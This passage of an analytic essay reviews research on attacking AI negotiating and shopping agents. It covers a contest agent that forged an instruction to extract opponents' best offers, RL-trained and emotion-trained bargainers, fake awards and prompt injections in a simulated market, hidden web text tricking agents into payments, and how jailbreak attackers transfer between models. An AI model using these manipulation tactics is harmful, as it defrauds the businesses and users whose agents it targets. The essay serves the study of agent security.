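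The opposing agents rated it badly, and the later version of the paper puts it in the bottom 12th percentile for these ratings. The agents answered a questionnaire designed for people about fairness, the relationship, and their satisfaction with the outcome and the process. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that the other agents found these negotiations deeply unsatisfactory.

The paper's own tables suggest a simpler explanation, which is that Inject+Voss often failed to reach a deal. After a deal, the average rating was about 5.6 or 5.7 in every exercise, and individual ratings varied little. The average rating when talks failed was far lower, as calculated from that figure, the overall averages and the deal rates. The fourth column below shows the spread between agents that differences in deal rates would produce if ratings depended only on whether the two sides agreed. The last column shows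 the actual spread. Both are standard deviations, which measure how far values typically lie from their average.

| Exercise | Rating after a deal | Rating after no deal | Spread expected from deal rates alone | Actual spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 5.7 | 3.4 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Chair | 5.7 | 3.4 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Employment | 5.6 | 2.3 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Rental | 5.6 | 2.2 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

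The match is close enough that an agent's rating mostly reflects how often it reached a deal. Inject+Voss therefore probably failed to reach agreement more often than most agents, but made up for this with very favourable terms when it succeeded. A buyer who wants one cheap lamp can accept more failed negotiations because there are other shops to try. Inject+Voss could instead be an exception, with counterparts that agreed to its terms and then rated it harshly.

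### Whether warmth and dominance still mattered

An attack gains nothing if it makes its target walk away, so the paper's findings on negotiating style are relevant to attackers too. Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and those ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

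In both versions, the main finding on warmth was that warm agents reached more deals but tended to get less from each one. In the table sale, the paper's statistical model associates a rise in warmth from 0 to 100 with $12 more per negotiation overall and $12 less per completed deal. The first version reported that warm agents earned more overall in the contract exercises. In the later version, they also did so in both furniture sales. They still got less per deal in three of the four exercises, with no clear difference in the chair sale.

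According to the first version's abstract, dominant agents claimed more value once they reached a deal. In the later tables, this effect is statistically clear in negotiations over the chair and the employment contract, but not over the table or the rental.

All these effects are small. Warmth and dominance together account for 1% or less of the variation in money or points across negotiations. The effects are also correlations, because entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways.

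MIT Sloan describes one entry, an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose author told it to use ruthless tactics. It struggled to claim much value because other agents kept walking away. But Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports a caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side treats it coldly. A small supplier's agent facing its only large customer might therefore stay through an attack that would have made a contest agent walk away.

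### What carried over to new targets

The contest's best evidence is on whether an attack transfers between opponents with different prompts. Pungas could practise on agents he had written himself, but in the final his entry faced 196 agents written by others, each of them six times across the three exercises. Over all those negotiations, it ranked near the top for value claimed. By contrast, the recycled sentences from 2019 had failed even against the agents they came from.

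Still, the new opponents differed from the practice ones only in the entrant's part of the prompt. The model, the temperature, the way messages arrived and the instruction to forget everything about negotiation were the same. About a third of the finalists reported considerable or extensive negotiating experience, but they may not have expected an opponent to forge an instruction.

At least one agent had a defence. NegoMate, which MIT Sloan names as the overall winner, worked through its goals, limits and likely trade-offs before making offers, and its prompt included safeguards to keep this reasoning from its opponents. Vaccaro and colleagues promised to release all transcripts and prompts once a journal accepted the paper, and *PNAS* published it in 2026. With those transcripts, anyone could count how often the injection got an answer and check whether NegoMate gave one to Inject+Voss.

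The evidence on domain transfer is weaker. A chair is much like a lamp, and entrants had practised on a rental contract, so only the employment contract was a new kind of problem. The paper's discussion of Inject+Voss does not break down the agent's success by exercise, and NegoMate appears to have earned the most points across the two contract exercises. But Pungas says that the last scenario, which he calls a consulting contract, decided the competition. This was probably the employment exercise, since its roles included a consultant, and his prize suggests that his agent did well there. There is also reason to expect the method to carry over, since an agent can list its best offers whether it is selling a chair or hiring someone.

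GPT-4o-mini played every part in the contest, so the results provide no evidence on whether attacks transfer between models. The contest also did not test deployment, because an agreement between two agents counted immediately, with no software to check the terms and no owner who could refuse to honour them. Pungas argues that companies should use the model only for language and have conventional algorithms do the arithmetic and check the limits. His employer sells negotiation systems, so he has a commercial interest in this advice, but it is sensible. However, a check on the final price would not undo the damage once an agent had disclosed its best offer. Keeping that figure out of the model's prompt would help more, because the model could not then disclose it.

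### The negotiations with people

The first version of the paper also reports that 259 people had so far completed 1,550 negotiations with the contest agents. It dates this count to March 2024, presumably a mistake for 2025, since Walsh places the competition in February 2025. The researchers estimated that a reliable ranking would need at least 100 negotiations per agent, but 1,550 spread evenly over the 197 finalists is about eight each.

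The later version has no updated count. It states that the work considers only negotiations between AI agents and leaves negotiations with people to future research. This is a pity, because a person haggling with an agent is much closer to a shop chatbot's situation than two copies of the same model negotiating with each other.

The paper still uses ratings by people to check the agents' ratings. The first version found a correlation of 0.54 between the two, using data from the human part of the contest. The later version replaces this with 0.576, based on 228 pairs of ratings from a separate study in which people negotiated with other people or with an AI and then rated the experience. A model without any contest prompt read each transcript, took on the person's role and filled in the same questionnaire. A correlation of 0.576 means that one set of ratings accounts for about a third of the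 variation in the other. Some of that agreement may reflect a shared preference for talks that end in a deal.

Even perfect agreement between people's and models' ratings would be no evidence that an injection works on a production system. The ratings describe a finished conversation, but an injection's success depends on whether the model treats a message as an instruction when it reads it. A person and a model could give the same exchange the same low rating even if only the model would have disclosed its best offer. Walsh notes that a person would probably recognise the request as inappropriate. Whether a company's agent would refuse it depends on its model, its instructions and how its software passes on the other party's messages, none of which the questionnaire measures.

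## Language models trained to bargain, tested on new counterparts

Two studies from 2026 involved more than one model, unlike the MIT competition. In each, researchers trained a language model to bargain and then tested it on counterparts that were not used in training. Cheng and colleagues never reported such a test for their 2019 attacker. The researchers in both 2026 studies aimed to produce agents that bargain well, not to attack other systems, and they ran every counterpart model themselves.

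### A buyer trained on price

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the buyer and the seller both start as copies of Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open-weight model. They haggle over products from 930 Amazon listings, 802 for training and 128 for testing. The buyer has a secret budget and the seller has a secret cost. Each message contains a formal action, such as an offer or an acceptance, so a program can read the price without interpreting the conversation.

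If the two sides agree on a price *P*, the buyer's reward is

(*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

where *B* is the buyer's budget and *C* the seller's cost. When the budget is above the cost, this is the share of the bargaining room that the buyer captures. A buyer with $100 to spend on the lamp, facing a seller with a $60 floor, earns 0.5 for a deal at $80 and 0.95 for a deal at $62. Failing to agree earns 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the message format, the negotiation ends and it receives −1.

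The 2019 reward depended on the target's private values, but this one uses the seller's cost only to put cheap and expensive goods on the same scale. An attacker who didn't know the cost could probably divide by the list price instead.

Software also checks the seller's replies and intercepts any that would sell below its cost, because the researchers didn't want the buyer to profit from "hallucinated" concessions. The buyer therefore trained against something like a shop whose price floor is enforced by ordinary code.

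In each training round, the buyer negotiated over 64 products, eight times each. The training algorithm compared the eight results for the same product and made the buyer's messages from the better negotiations more likely. Sixty rounds come to about 30,700 negotiations, more than three times as many as the 2019 attacker practiced on.

The buyer first learned to open with much lower offers. By about the twelfth round, its offers were so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock. After the twentieth round, it opened a little higher and reached deals again. From the thirtieth, it lowered its opening offers again while still closing about 90% of deals. The researchers attribute this last phase to persuasive skills the buyer had learned by then.

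The sample conversations suggest that the opening offer accounted for much of the difference in price. The product was a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer, with a budget of $56, opened at $50, revealed its budget in its second message and paid the full $56. The trained buyer opened at $10 and mentioned a tight budget, and the seller immediately replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer tried $25, then bluffed that $30 was the most it could pay, and got the cologne for $30.

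### Sellers it had not practised on

The researchers tested the trained buyer and much larger models without this training on the 128 held-out products. Only one of the new sellers ran on a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The begging, insulting and unyielding sellers were the training seller with a short paragraph added to its instructions. The table gives each buyer's average reward.

| Seller | Trained Qwen3-30B | Untrained Qwen3-30B | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Kimi K2 |
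|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seller | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Begging | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | −0.37 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.07 |

The GPT-5.4 buyer's results against the insulting and unyielding sellers come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives lower figures, 0.13 and 0.00, but the trained buyer outperforms GPT-5.4 on both sets of figures.

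Against the GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer lost nearly half of its reward. Most of the drop probably reflects a tougher seller rather than overfitting, because the other buyers had no practice partner to overfit to and lost a larger share. The GPT-5.4 buyer lost more than half of its reward, and the DeepSeek and Kimi buyers lost even more. The trained buyer still got 0.23 more than the GPT-5.4 buyer did from the same seller, which would be about $9 per negotiation in the lamp sale, with $40 between the two limits. But it reached a deal in only 75% of negotiations, compared with 91% for the GPT-5.4 buyer.

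By a rough estimate that excludes penalties for going over budget, a little more than half of the improvement in bargaining carried over to the new seller, GPT-5.4. Compared with the untrained Qwen3-30B, training added 0.75 points against the old seller and 0.68 against GPT-5.4, but the untrained buyer's penalties account for part of both gains. It lost a full point each time it went over budget, which happened in 10% of its negotiations with the old seller and 32% with GPT-5.4. Without those penalties, training added about 0.65 points against the old seller and 0.36 against GPT-5.4.

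The paper also reports the share of the bargaining room that the buyer captured per completed deal, but those figures are hard to trust. Against GPT-5.4, the trained buyer's share per deal is given as 0.41, the same as its average reward over all negotiations, even though a quarter of those negotiations failed and counted as zero. That average implies a share of about 0.54 per completed deal.

### Whether emotional tactics paid

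Researchers have tried social tactics on language models since at least 2024, when Bianchi and colleagues introduced NegotiationArena, a platform where models played ultimatum games, traded goods and haggled over prices. Models could change their payoffs by feigning desperation or acting aggressively. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, put the improvement at up to 20%.

Readers can use the newer study to check whether such tactics helped its sellers. In each deal, the seller gets whatever part of the bargaining room the buyer doesn't capture, so the seller's average share is roughly the deal rate minus the buyer's reward, once the few budget penalties are added back to that reward.

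| Seller | Share kept against the GPT-5.4 buyer | Share kept against the trained buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Training seller | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Begging | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Insulting | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Unyielding | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.34 |

None of the three personas did better than the ordinary seller against the GPT-5.4 buyer, even using the main text's lower figures for that buyer. The paper attributes the weak results of general-purpose models against the begging seller to "artificial empathy", but the GPT-5.4 buyer earned almost as much from that seller as from the ordinary one. It rarely gave in to the unyielding seller, reaching a deal in only 7% of negotiations.

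Telling the seller to be stubborn nearly doubled its share against the trained buyer. A shop could easily copy that instruction, but it would fail to close almost every sale with customers who bargain like the GPT-5.4 buyer. Running the seller on a stronger model raised its share against both buyers.

### Emotional bargaining learned from recordings

The trained buyer and the 2019 attacker both learned by practising against an opponent that responded to their moves. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead trained the negotiator in *EmoDistill* entirely on recorded conversations. In their main setting, a creditor wants a debt paid within a few days and the debtor wants more time. The other three settings are disaster rescue, surgery scheduling and a student's bedtime.

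For each setting, Qwen3.5-Plus played both sides of 8,000 negotiations. Before each of the creditor's messages, software picked one of 28 emotion labels at random, such as anger or joy, and told the model to write in that tone. The debtor's tone stayed neutral. The researchers then scored the negotiations in two ways. Qwen3.5-Plus rated every creditor message from 1 to 10, and a formula gave higher scores to negotiations in which the debtor moved further than the creditor, especially early on. The formula also added 2 points for an agreement or subtracted 2 for a failure.

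Two components learned from these scores. A selector used the formula's scores to estimate which emotion tends to work best at each point in a conversation. A writer, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, learned to phrase messages in the chosen emotion. It first imitated the top quarter of recorded messages, ranked on a mix of both scores. Training then made messages more likely if the judge scored them above average and less likely if it scored them below, while keeping the writer close to its earlier version.

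Training required no new negotiations, and the model fees for all four settings, including the main tests, came to about $45. An attacker could practise this way without alerting a shop, but would still need many conversations with a similar system.

Long and colleagues measure success and utility. Success is the percentage of negotiations that end in agreement. Utility is how far the final deal moves from the counterpart's opening position toward the agent's target, as a percentage of the distance between them. If a debtor asks for 90 days, the creditor's agent wants 30 and they settle on 45, utility is 75. Failed negotiations count as zero. The formula doesn't include a reservation price, so a high utility doesn't show whether the debtor accepted something worse than no deal.

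Against Qwen3.5-Plus in the debt setting, EmoDistill reached a utility of 72.2, compared with 8.8 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. Random emotions with no learning scored 40.6, so much of the improvement came from using emotion at all. This fits NegotiationArena's results better than the sellers' personas do, perhaps because the tone varied during the conversation. The gains were less consistent in other settings. In disaster rescue, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B did better than EmoDistill, 37.9 to 30.0.

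### Success on large models and failure on a small one

The researchers then tested EmoDistill in the debt setting against models not used in its training. The table gives utility, with success in brackets.

| Version of the negotiator | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selector, untrained writer | 27.8 (50%) | 35.6 (70%) | 18.0 (30%) |
| Selector, untrained writer | 19.4 (70%) | 44.1 (100%) | 62.1 (85%) |
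| Selector, writer trained by imitation | 54.3 (100%) | 59.9 (100%) | 17.2 (30%) |
| Full EmoDistill | 68.9 (100%) | 68.9 (100%) | 13.3 (25%) |

Each result rests on only 20 scenarios. A further test on 100 new debt scenarios against DeepSeek-V3 gave a similar utility of 65.1, with 99% success, so transfer to that model looks solid for debt negotiations. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and current models may respond differently.

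Qwen2.5-3B is capable of completing a negotiation, since it reached agreement in 17 of 20 when the writer was untrained (second row). In the same row, the selector's emotions worked better on Qwen2.5-3B than on either of the other models, so their effect is probably not limited to large models.

The remaining possible cause is the learned wording. Utility collapsed immediately after the writer's imitation training, and the second stage made little further difference. The main problem was failure to reach agreement, since full EmoDistill still averaged a utility of 53.1 in the five negotiations it completed.

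The writer had learned from messages that one large model wrote to another. A large debtor model may treat a firm, dated demand as something to negotiate over, while a small one may repeat itself, miss an implied offer or never clearly accept. These are guesses, and the experiments don't distinguish between them. The experiments also don't show that size is responsible, because they included only one small counterpart, and its training differed from the others' too. Qwen2.5-3B comes from the same developer as both the writer and the model that produced the recordings, but that didn't help.

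Learned wording can't account for every failure to agree. In another of the paper's experiments, an untrained negotiator and several trained versions played one another in the debt setting, and no pairing reached agreement in more than 15% of negotiations. Two copies of the untrained negotiator agreed in only 5%.

The ranking of the versions reversed between the two models. The selector with an untrained writer was the worst version against DeepSeek-V3 and the best against Qwen2.5-3B. An attacker who doesn't know which model a shop uses would not know which version to choose, and a cheaper model would not necessarily be an easier target.

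EmoDistill also transferred poorly between kinds of negotiation. The version trained on debts reached agreement in every bedtime scenario, but with a utility of only 9.8, compared with 52.6 for the version trained on bedtimes and 45.9 for an untrained Qwen3.5-Plus. These results don't fit well with Long and colleagues' suggestion that a negotiator may learn to push a number in one direction and fail when it needs to push the other way. A lower number is better for the agent in both the debt and bedtime settings, yet transfer from debts to bedtimes was very weak. The version trained on surgery scheduling, where a higher number is better, scored 64.3 on debts, not far below the 72.2 of the version trained on debts.

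### What good bargaining says about attacks

The trained buyer's aim is close to an attacker's. When price is the only issue, a reward for the buyer's share and the 2019 reward for advantage both favour the lowest price. They differ mainly on poor deals, where a buyer rewarded for advantage does better by walking away than by accepting less than half of the bargaining room, while the trained buyer gains from any deal within its budget.

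The larger difference is that these models learned to haggle, while an attacker might use a fake instruction or a message that exploits a quirk in one model. The results are evidence that a model can learn to haggle against one counterpart and use that skill on another, but they don't show that those attacks would transfer equally well. Haggling may transfer more easily, because every seller has to respond to offers somehow. But the training also discouraged some methods an attacker might use. Software blocked any sale below cost, and EmoDistill's judge marked down empty threats and ultimatums that might end the conversation. An agent trained to attack might therefore do better or worse than these two on an unfamiliar target.

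The buyer captured 77% of the bargaining room from its training seller even though software enforced that seller's minimum price, so a price floor, a common safeguard, would not be enough on its own to protect a shop from it. How the buyer would fare against a production system is unknown. The sellers in these tests followed instructions and a message format that the researchers had written, and no staff reviewed their deals.

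### Opening offers as a shared weakness

If a bargaining policy works on several models, they may share a weakness, possibly susceptibility to the first number in the conversation. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and colour, and randomly varied how much each side valued each term. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price had little to do with how much either side valued price, but closely followed the first price anyone proposed.

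The sellers also made concessions for little or no price benefit. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the final price differed by less than $1,000 on average from the price when the buyer gave way. Telling the seller what the buyer valued most lowered the seller's score by 0.044 and raised the buyer's by 0.069, on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is ideal.

A strong response to opening offers would help explain why the trained buyer did well against GPT-5.4, since a buyer can open low without knowing the seller's cost or which model the seller runs on. But Cosentino and colleagues observed opening prices rather than setting them, so another factor may have affected both the opening and final prices. A low opening also isn't enough on its own, since the trained buyer's very low offers led to deadlock at first.

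Shah and colleagues compared people with four small OpenAI models in a house sale where the seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People's offers centred on about $230,000, which was also their median price. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself, and all four buyers anchored their offers at $225,000. That was also the median price for two of the models, while the other two had medians of $226,300 and $228,500. In further tests, the models still opened at the extremes when the researchers changed which side had the better alternative or the tighter deadline.

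Researchers could test how much of the trained buyer's success comes from its opening offers by telling an untrained model to open very low but otherwise bargain as usual, then comparing the two against the same sellers. The untrained buyers in the reinforcement-learning study all used the standard instructions, so part of the trained buyer's lead may come from low opening offers that one extra sentence in the instructions could have produced. In that case, an attacker could get some of the same benefit without training a model.

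## One attack tried on many models

Researchers tested the trained buyer and EmoDistill on only a few new models each. Those who study shopping and web-browsing agents have tested a single attack on many more. In the simplest design, they write an attack once and change only the model that receives it, so any difference in the outcome comes from the model.

### Five manipulations in a simulated market

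*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. A customer's agent might be asked to find a certain dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. It searches for restaurants, exchanges messages with them, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The researchers ran one market with fictional Mexican restaurants and another with fictional contractors.

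The customer's score for a purchase is

*V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is the value of the order to the customer, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the business supplies everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price. If a dish costs $11 on average, buying it at that price scores 11, but buying it from a restaurant without the requested seating scores −11. A bad purchase therefore leaves the customer worse off than no purchase, which was impossible in the 2019 game.

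The attacks were short texts in a business's description of itself. Three made false claims about awards, reviews or the safety of rival businesses. The other two were prompt injections, a basic one disguised as a system instruction to choose the business and a stronger one disguised as an emergency alert about its rivals. An honest description was the control. The researchers counted how many payments the manipulative business received, out of a possible three.

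| Customer's agent | Effect of false claims | Effect of prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Little | Little |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little | Some, from the stronger version in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | More payments | Often captured every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Many more payments, especially for awards and reviews | Often captured every payment |
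| Qwen3-4B | Many more payments, especially for awards and reviews | Often captured every payment |

The paper's figure for Gemini is confusing because the paper describes the average payment as "dropping to 1.6" under the stronger injection, although a successful attack should raise payments to the attacker. A count of successful attacks can also make an incompetent agent look secure. A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, made few payments to manipulative businesses, but it made few payments to anyone because it often stopped before completing a purchase.

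Bansal and colleagues describe the results as a divide by size and capability. GPT-4o doesn't fit this well, since it was a leading commercial model when OpenAI released it in 2024. Skill at ordinary shopping didn't predict resistance to manipulation either. GPT-OSS-20B got better results for its customers than GPT-4o in the restaurant market, but was still among the easiest models to manipulate. The MIT contest used GPT-4o-mini, which belongs to the same family as GPT-4o, so Inject+Voss may have faced unusually easy targets.

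In a separate test, every model, including the most resistant one, strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o took the first proposal every time under some conditions. The least biased result was GPT-4.1's in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. That ratio of about 4.5 is well below the 10 to 30 given in the paper's abstract, but still large. A seller could profit from this bias just by answering quickly, and a filter for malicious text would not detect it. Similarly, the first price in Cosentino and colleagues' car sales predicted the final one.

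The researchers wrote the texts without tuning them to any model, so the experiment doesn't show how much less effective a tuned attack becomes on a new model. The experiment also measures which business gets the sale, not how good the price is. An agent that picks a restaurant because of fake awards may still get its customer the right meal at a fair price.

### A payment scam found on live websites

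Researchers usually develop an attack in a laboratory, but in 2026 the security company Zscaler started with scam websites that were already online. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes the sites and a test of their hidden text on 26 language models. The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no real money.

An indirect prompt injection is malicious text that reaches the model through content the agent reads while doing a task, such as a web page. The first scam site posed as documentation for a programming tool. Text hidden from human visitors told AI agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The site also openly asked human developers for the money.

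Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, told it to help developers, and gave it no spending limit. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company reports one verdict for each model and no success rates, so a model that refused might still have paid on another attempt.

The missing spending limit probably mattered little, since few limits would block a $3 purchase. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the scammers may have chosen sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' usual limits.

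The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text telling models to treat it as the authoritative address. No model accepted the fake site when the researchers also supplied the real one. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when given other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given no other sources.

The two models that accepted the fake DeBank site had refused to pay on the first site, and the four that paid had rejected the fake DeBank. Sonnet 4.5 had also been almost immune to the manipulations in *Magentic Marketplace*. A model's resistance to one attack is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to another. Context also mattered a great deal, and it could in bargaining too. A seller agent that can look up what similar lamps sell for can check a buyer's claims against those prices.

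The scam was live, but there is no good evidence that it ever took money from an agent. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media notes that none matched the small sum the site requested. Zscaler suspects that the larger payments came from earlier scams. Zscaler, which sells protection against such sites, claims that the tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", but sandbox tests can't support that claim.

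Four successes in 26 could still be enough for this kind of scam, because the website's owner profits if a few of the agents that visit run on a vulnerable model. But a buyer who wants a cheap lamp from one particular shop needs an attack that works on that shop's model.

### Reusing a text and reusing an attacker

Two studies outside bargaining measured how well an attack tuned on one model works on another. In *AdvAgent*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested web agents, which click and type on websites for a user. For each of four types of website, they took the text of 25 attacks that had worked on a GPT-4V agent and tried it on a Gemini 1.5 agent (both models are now obsolete). They also tuned new attacks on Gemini itself.

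| Type of website | Attacks reused from GPT-4V | Attacks tuned on Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0% | 99.2% |
| Medical | 60% | 100% |
| Housing | 4% | 100% |
| Cooking | 8% | 100% |
| Average | 18.0% | 99.8% |

All the reused attacks had succeeded on GPT-4V, so their success rate fell from 100% to 18%. The rate differed greatly between types of website. Of the 18 attacks that still worked, 15 were on medical sites. On the other three types, 3 out of 75 worked.

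Attacks tuned on Gemini almost always worked, so Gemini was not hard to attack. The reused attacks must have failed because they depended on something particular to GPT-4V. A shop whose system withstands a borrowed attack could be just as exposed to an attacker who can practise on that system.

Tuning an attack on a model other than the target may be worse than not tuning it at all. Attacks that GPT-4 wrote without feedback from the target worked on Gemini 28.0% of the time, compared with 18.0% for attacks tuned on GPT-4V, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Attacks that the researchers tuned on an open-weight model, using an older method, never worked on either agent. This is evidence against the suggestion from jailbreak research that an attacker can tune a text on an open-weight model for use on a commercial one.

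When Xu and colleagues kept GPT-4V as the model but moved successful attacks to another position on the page, the success rate also fell, to 71.0% on average and 26.0% on finance sites. When they changed the attack's goal, 98.5% still succeeded.

The 18% figure may be too low for bargaining, because Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent took one exact action. An attack on the lamp seller can partly succeed, by taking $10 off the price instead of $18.

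He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested policy transfer in *Not All Turns Matter*. They trained an attacker to jailbreak models over several turns of conversation, then had it write new messages to models it had not practised on. The table gives the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, on which the attacker succeeded in one conversation.

| Attacker trained on | Tested on Llama 3.1 8B | Tested on Qwen2.5 7B |
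|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 23.1% | 44.9% |
| The tested model itself | 79.7% | 87.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b only | 56.0% | Much higher than on Llama |
| gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5% (not transfer) | 90.6% |

Training on gpt-oss-20b alone raised success on Llama by about 33 points, while training on Llama raised it by about 57. Nearly 60% of the benefit carried over to a model the attacker had not trained against. The trained buyer's improvement in haggling shrank by a similar proportion when it moved to GPT-5.4.

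The attacker with two practice partners did even better on Qwen. It scored an average of 89.6% across the paper's three sets of harmful requests, close to the 90.9% scored by an attacker trained on Qwen itself. He et al. conclude that practising on stronger and more varied partners produces an attacker that transfers better to other models.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. The two-target attacker's high score on Llama doesn't support it, because that attacker was trained against Llama. Qwen was the only open model it had not been trained against, and also the easiest of the three for an untrained attacker. The attacker trained only on gpt-oss-20b did well on Qwen too, so the second training target may have contributed less than the headline comparison suggests.

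He and colleagues also tried the two-target attacker on commercial models it had never practised on. It succeeded on 96.7% of requests with GPT-4o and 93.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker had up to five conversations per request, and a different model judged success, so these figures aren't comparable with the table. If the five conversations were independent, the success rates for a single conversation would still be high, at least 49% and 41%.

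### Why a reacting attacker may keep more of its strength

In these two studies, a reused text kept less of its effectiveness than a reused trained attacker. The 2019 results are consistent with this, since the trained attacker beat the RL agent but its recycled sentences did not. However, Xu and colleagues studied web agents and He and colleagues studied jailbreaks, in different years and with different models and definitions of success. A cleaner comparison would take the messages an attacker used successfully on one model, then test both those exact messages and the live attacker on a second model.

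The live attacker will probably do better, because a tuned text can overfit to its original target. Xu and colleagues found pairs of texts that differed by one word, where one worked and the other failed. A text that depends this much on its exact wording is unlikely to work on a model that responds to the wording slightly differently.

An attacker that reacts to replies can also correct its mistakes. Suppose a buyer sends a prepared message that once got the lamp for $62 to a shop that won't sell it for less than $75. The shop refuses, and the attack ends there. An attacker that reads the refusal can raise its offer, ask what price would be acceptable, or try another approach, and might get the lamp for $77. Inject+Voss combined both methods.

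Some of the advantage may come simply from having more chances. If each message had an 18% chance of working and the chances were independent, five different messages would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.18)⁵ ≈ 0.63

An attacker with no skill at reading replies could therefore raise its success rate from 18% to 63% just by sending more messages. In practice the chances are not independent, because a target that has refused one suspicious message may be more likely to refuse the next. A shop can also end the conversation.

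Training an attacker against several models should help further, because training rewards a tactic that works on all of them more often than one that works on only some. But the tactics it learns can still fail against a new target. EmoDistill wrote a new message at every turn, yet its learned wording failed against the small Qwen model.

Attackers that adapt to the target's replies may be better suited to bargaining than to jailbreaking. A target that rejects an offer often makes a counteroffer, which gives the attacker a number to use, while a refused jailbreak reveals little beyond the refusal.

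### What the 2026 injection tests measure

Developers publish their own tests of prompt injection in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In the latest figures, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also gives 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions.

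Anthropic reports similar progress. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8.

The developers' figures aren't comparable because each company chooses its own tests. VentureBeat compared four developers' documents and found that Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. One of those models, Gemini 3 Flash, was among the four that paid in Zscaler's test.

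An attack's success rate against a model also depends on the environment the model is working in and how many times the attacker can try. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

Repeating an attack raises its success rate less than it would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independent attempts would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The gap is probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts help little in the hardest ones.

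Fixed texts can also make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely reacted to the prepared manipulations in *Magentic Marketplace*, but when Anthropic tested the same model in browser use against an attacker that adapted to it, 13.8% of attacks succeeded. Improved safeguards around the model reduced this to 1.9%. The tasks differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a model can resist a well-known text and still fail against an attacker who adapts. The safeguards' large effect also shows that tests of a bare model can overstate the danger to a production system.

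OpenAI's newest figures from its internal injection tests may not show how well Astra resists unfamiliar attackers, because the tests use GPT-Red, the same automated attacker that Astra was trained to resist. The 2019 negotiating agent also improved most against the attacker it trained with. Astra may well resist unfamiliar attackers too. For jailbreaks, OpenAI tested it against attackers kept out of training and reports an improvement over earlier models.

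The figure for direct attacks is the most relevant to a shop, because a customer who chats with the shop's agent is its user. If the owner tells the agent never to sell a lamp below $60, a customer who claims that the owner has changed the rule is trying to override that instruction. A model as resistant as Astra would probably reject both this claim and the false system instruction in Inject+Voss.

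Many bargaining attacks don't ask the model to break any instruction. Jailbreak tests count harmful content, and injection tests count actions that the user or developer did not want. A seller agent that accepts $62 for a lamp produces no forbidden content and does what its owner deployed it to do, so a safety filter would have nothing to block. This could make bargaining attacks easier than jailbreaks, because the attacker doesn't have to overcome safety training.

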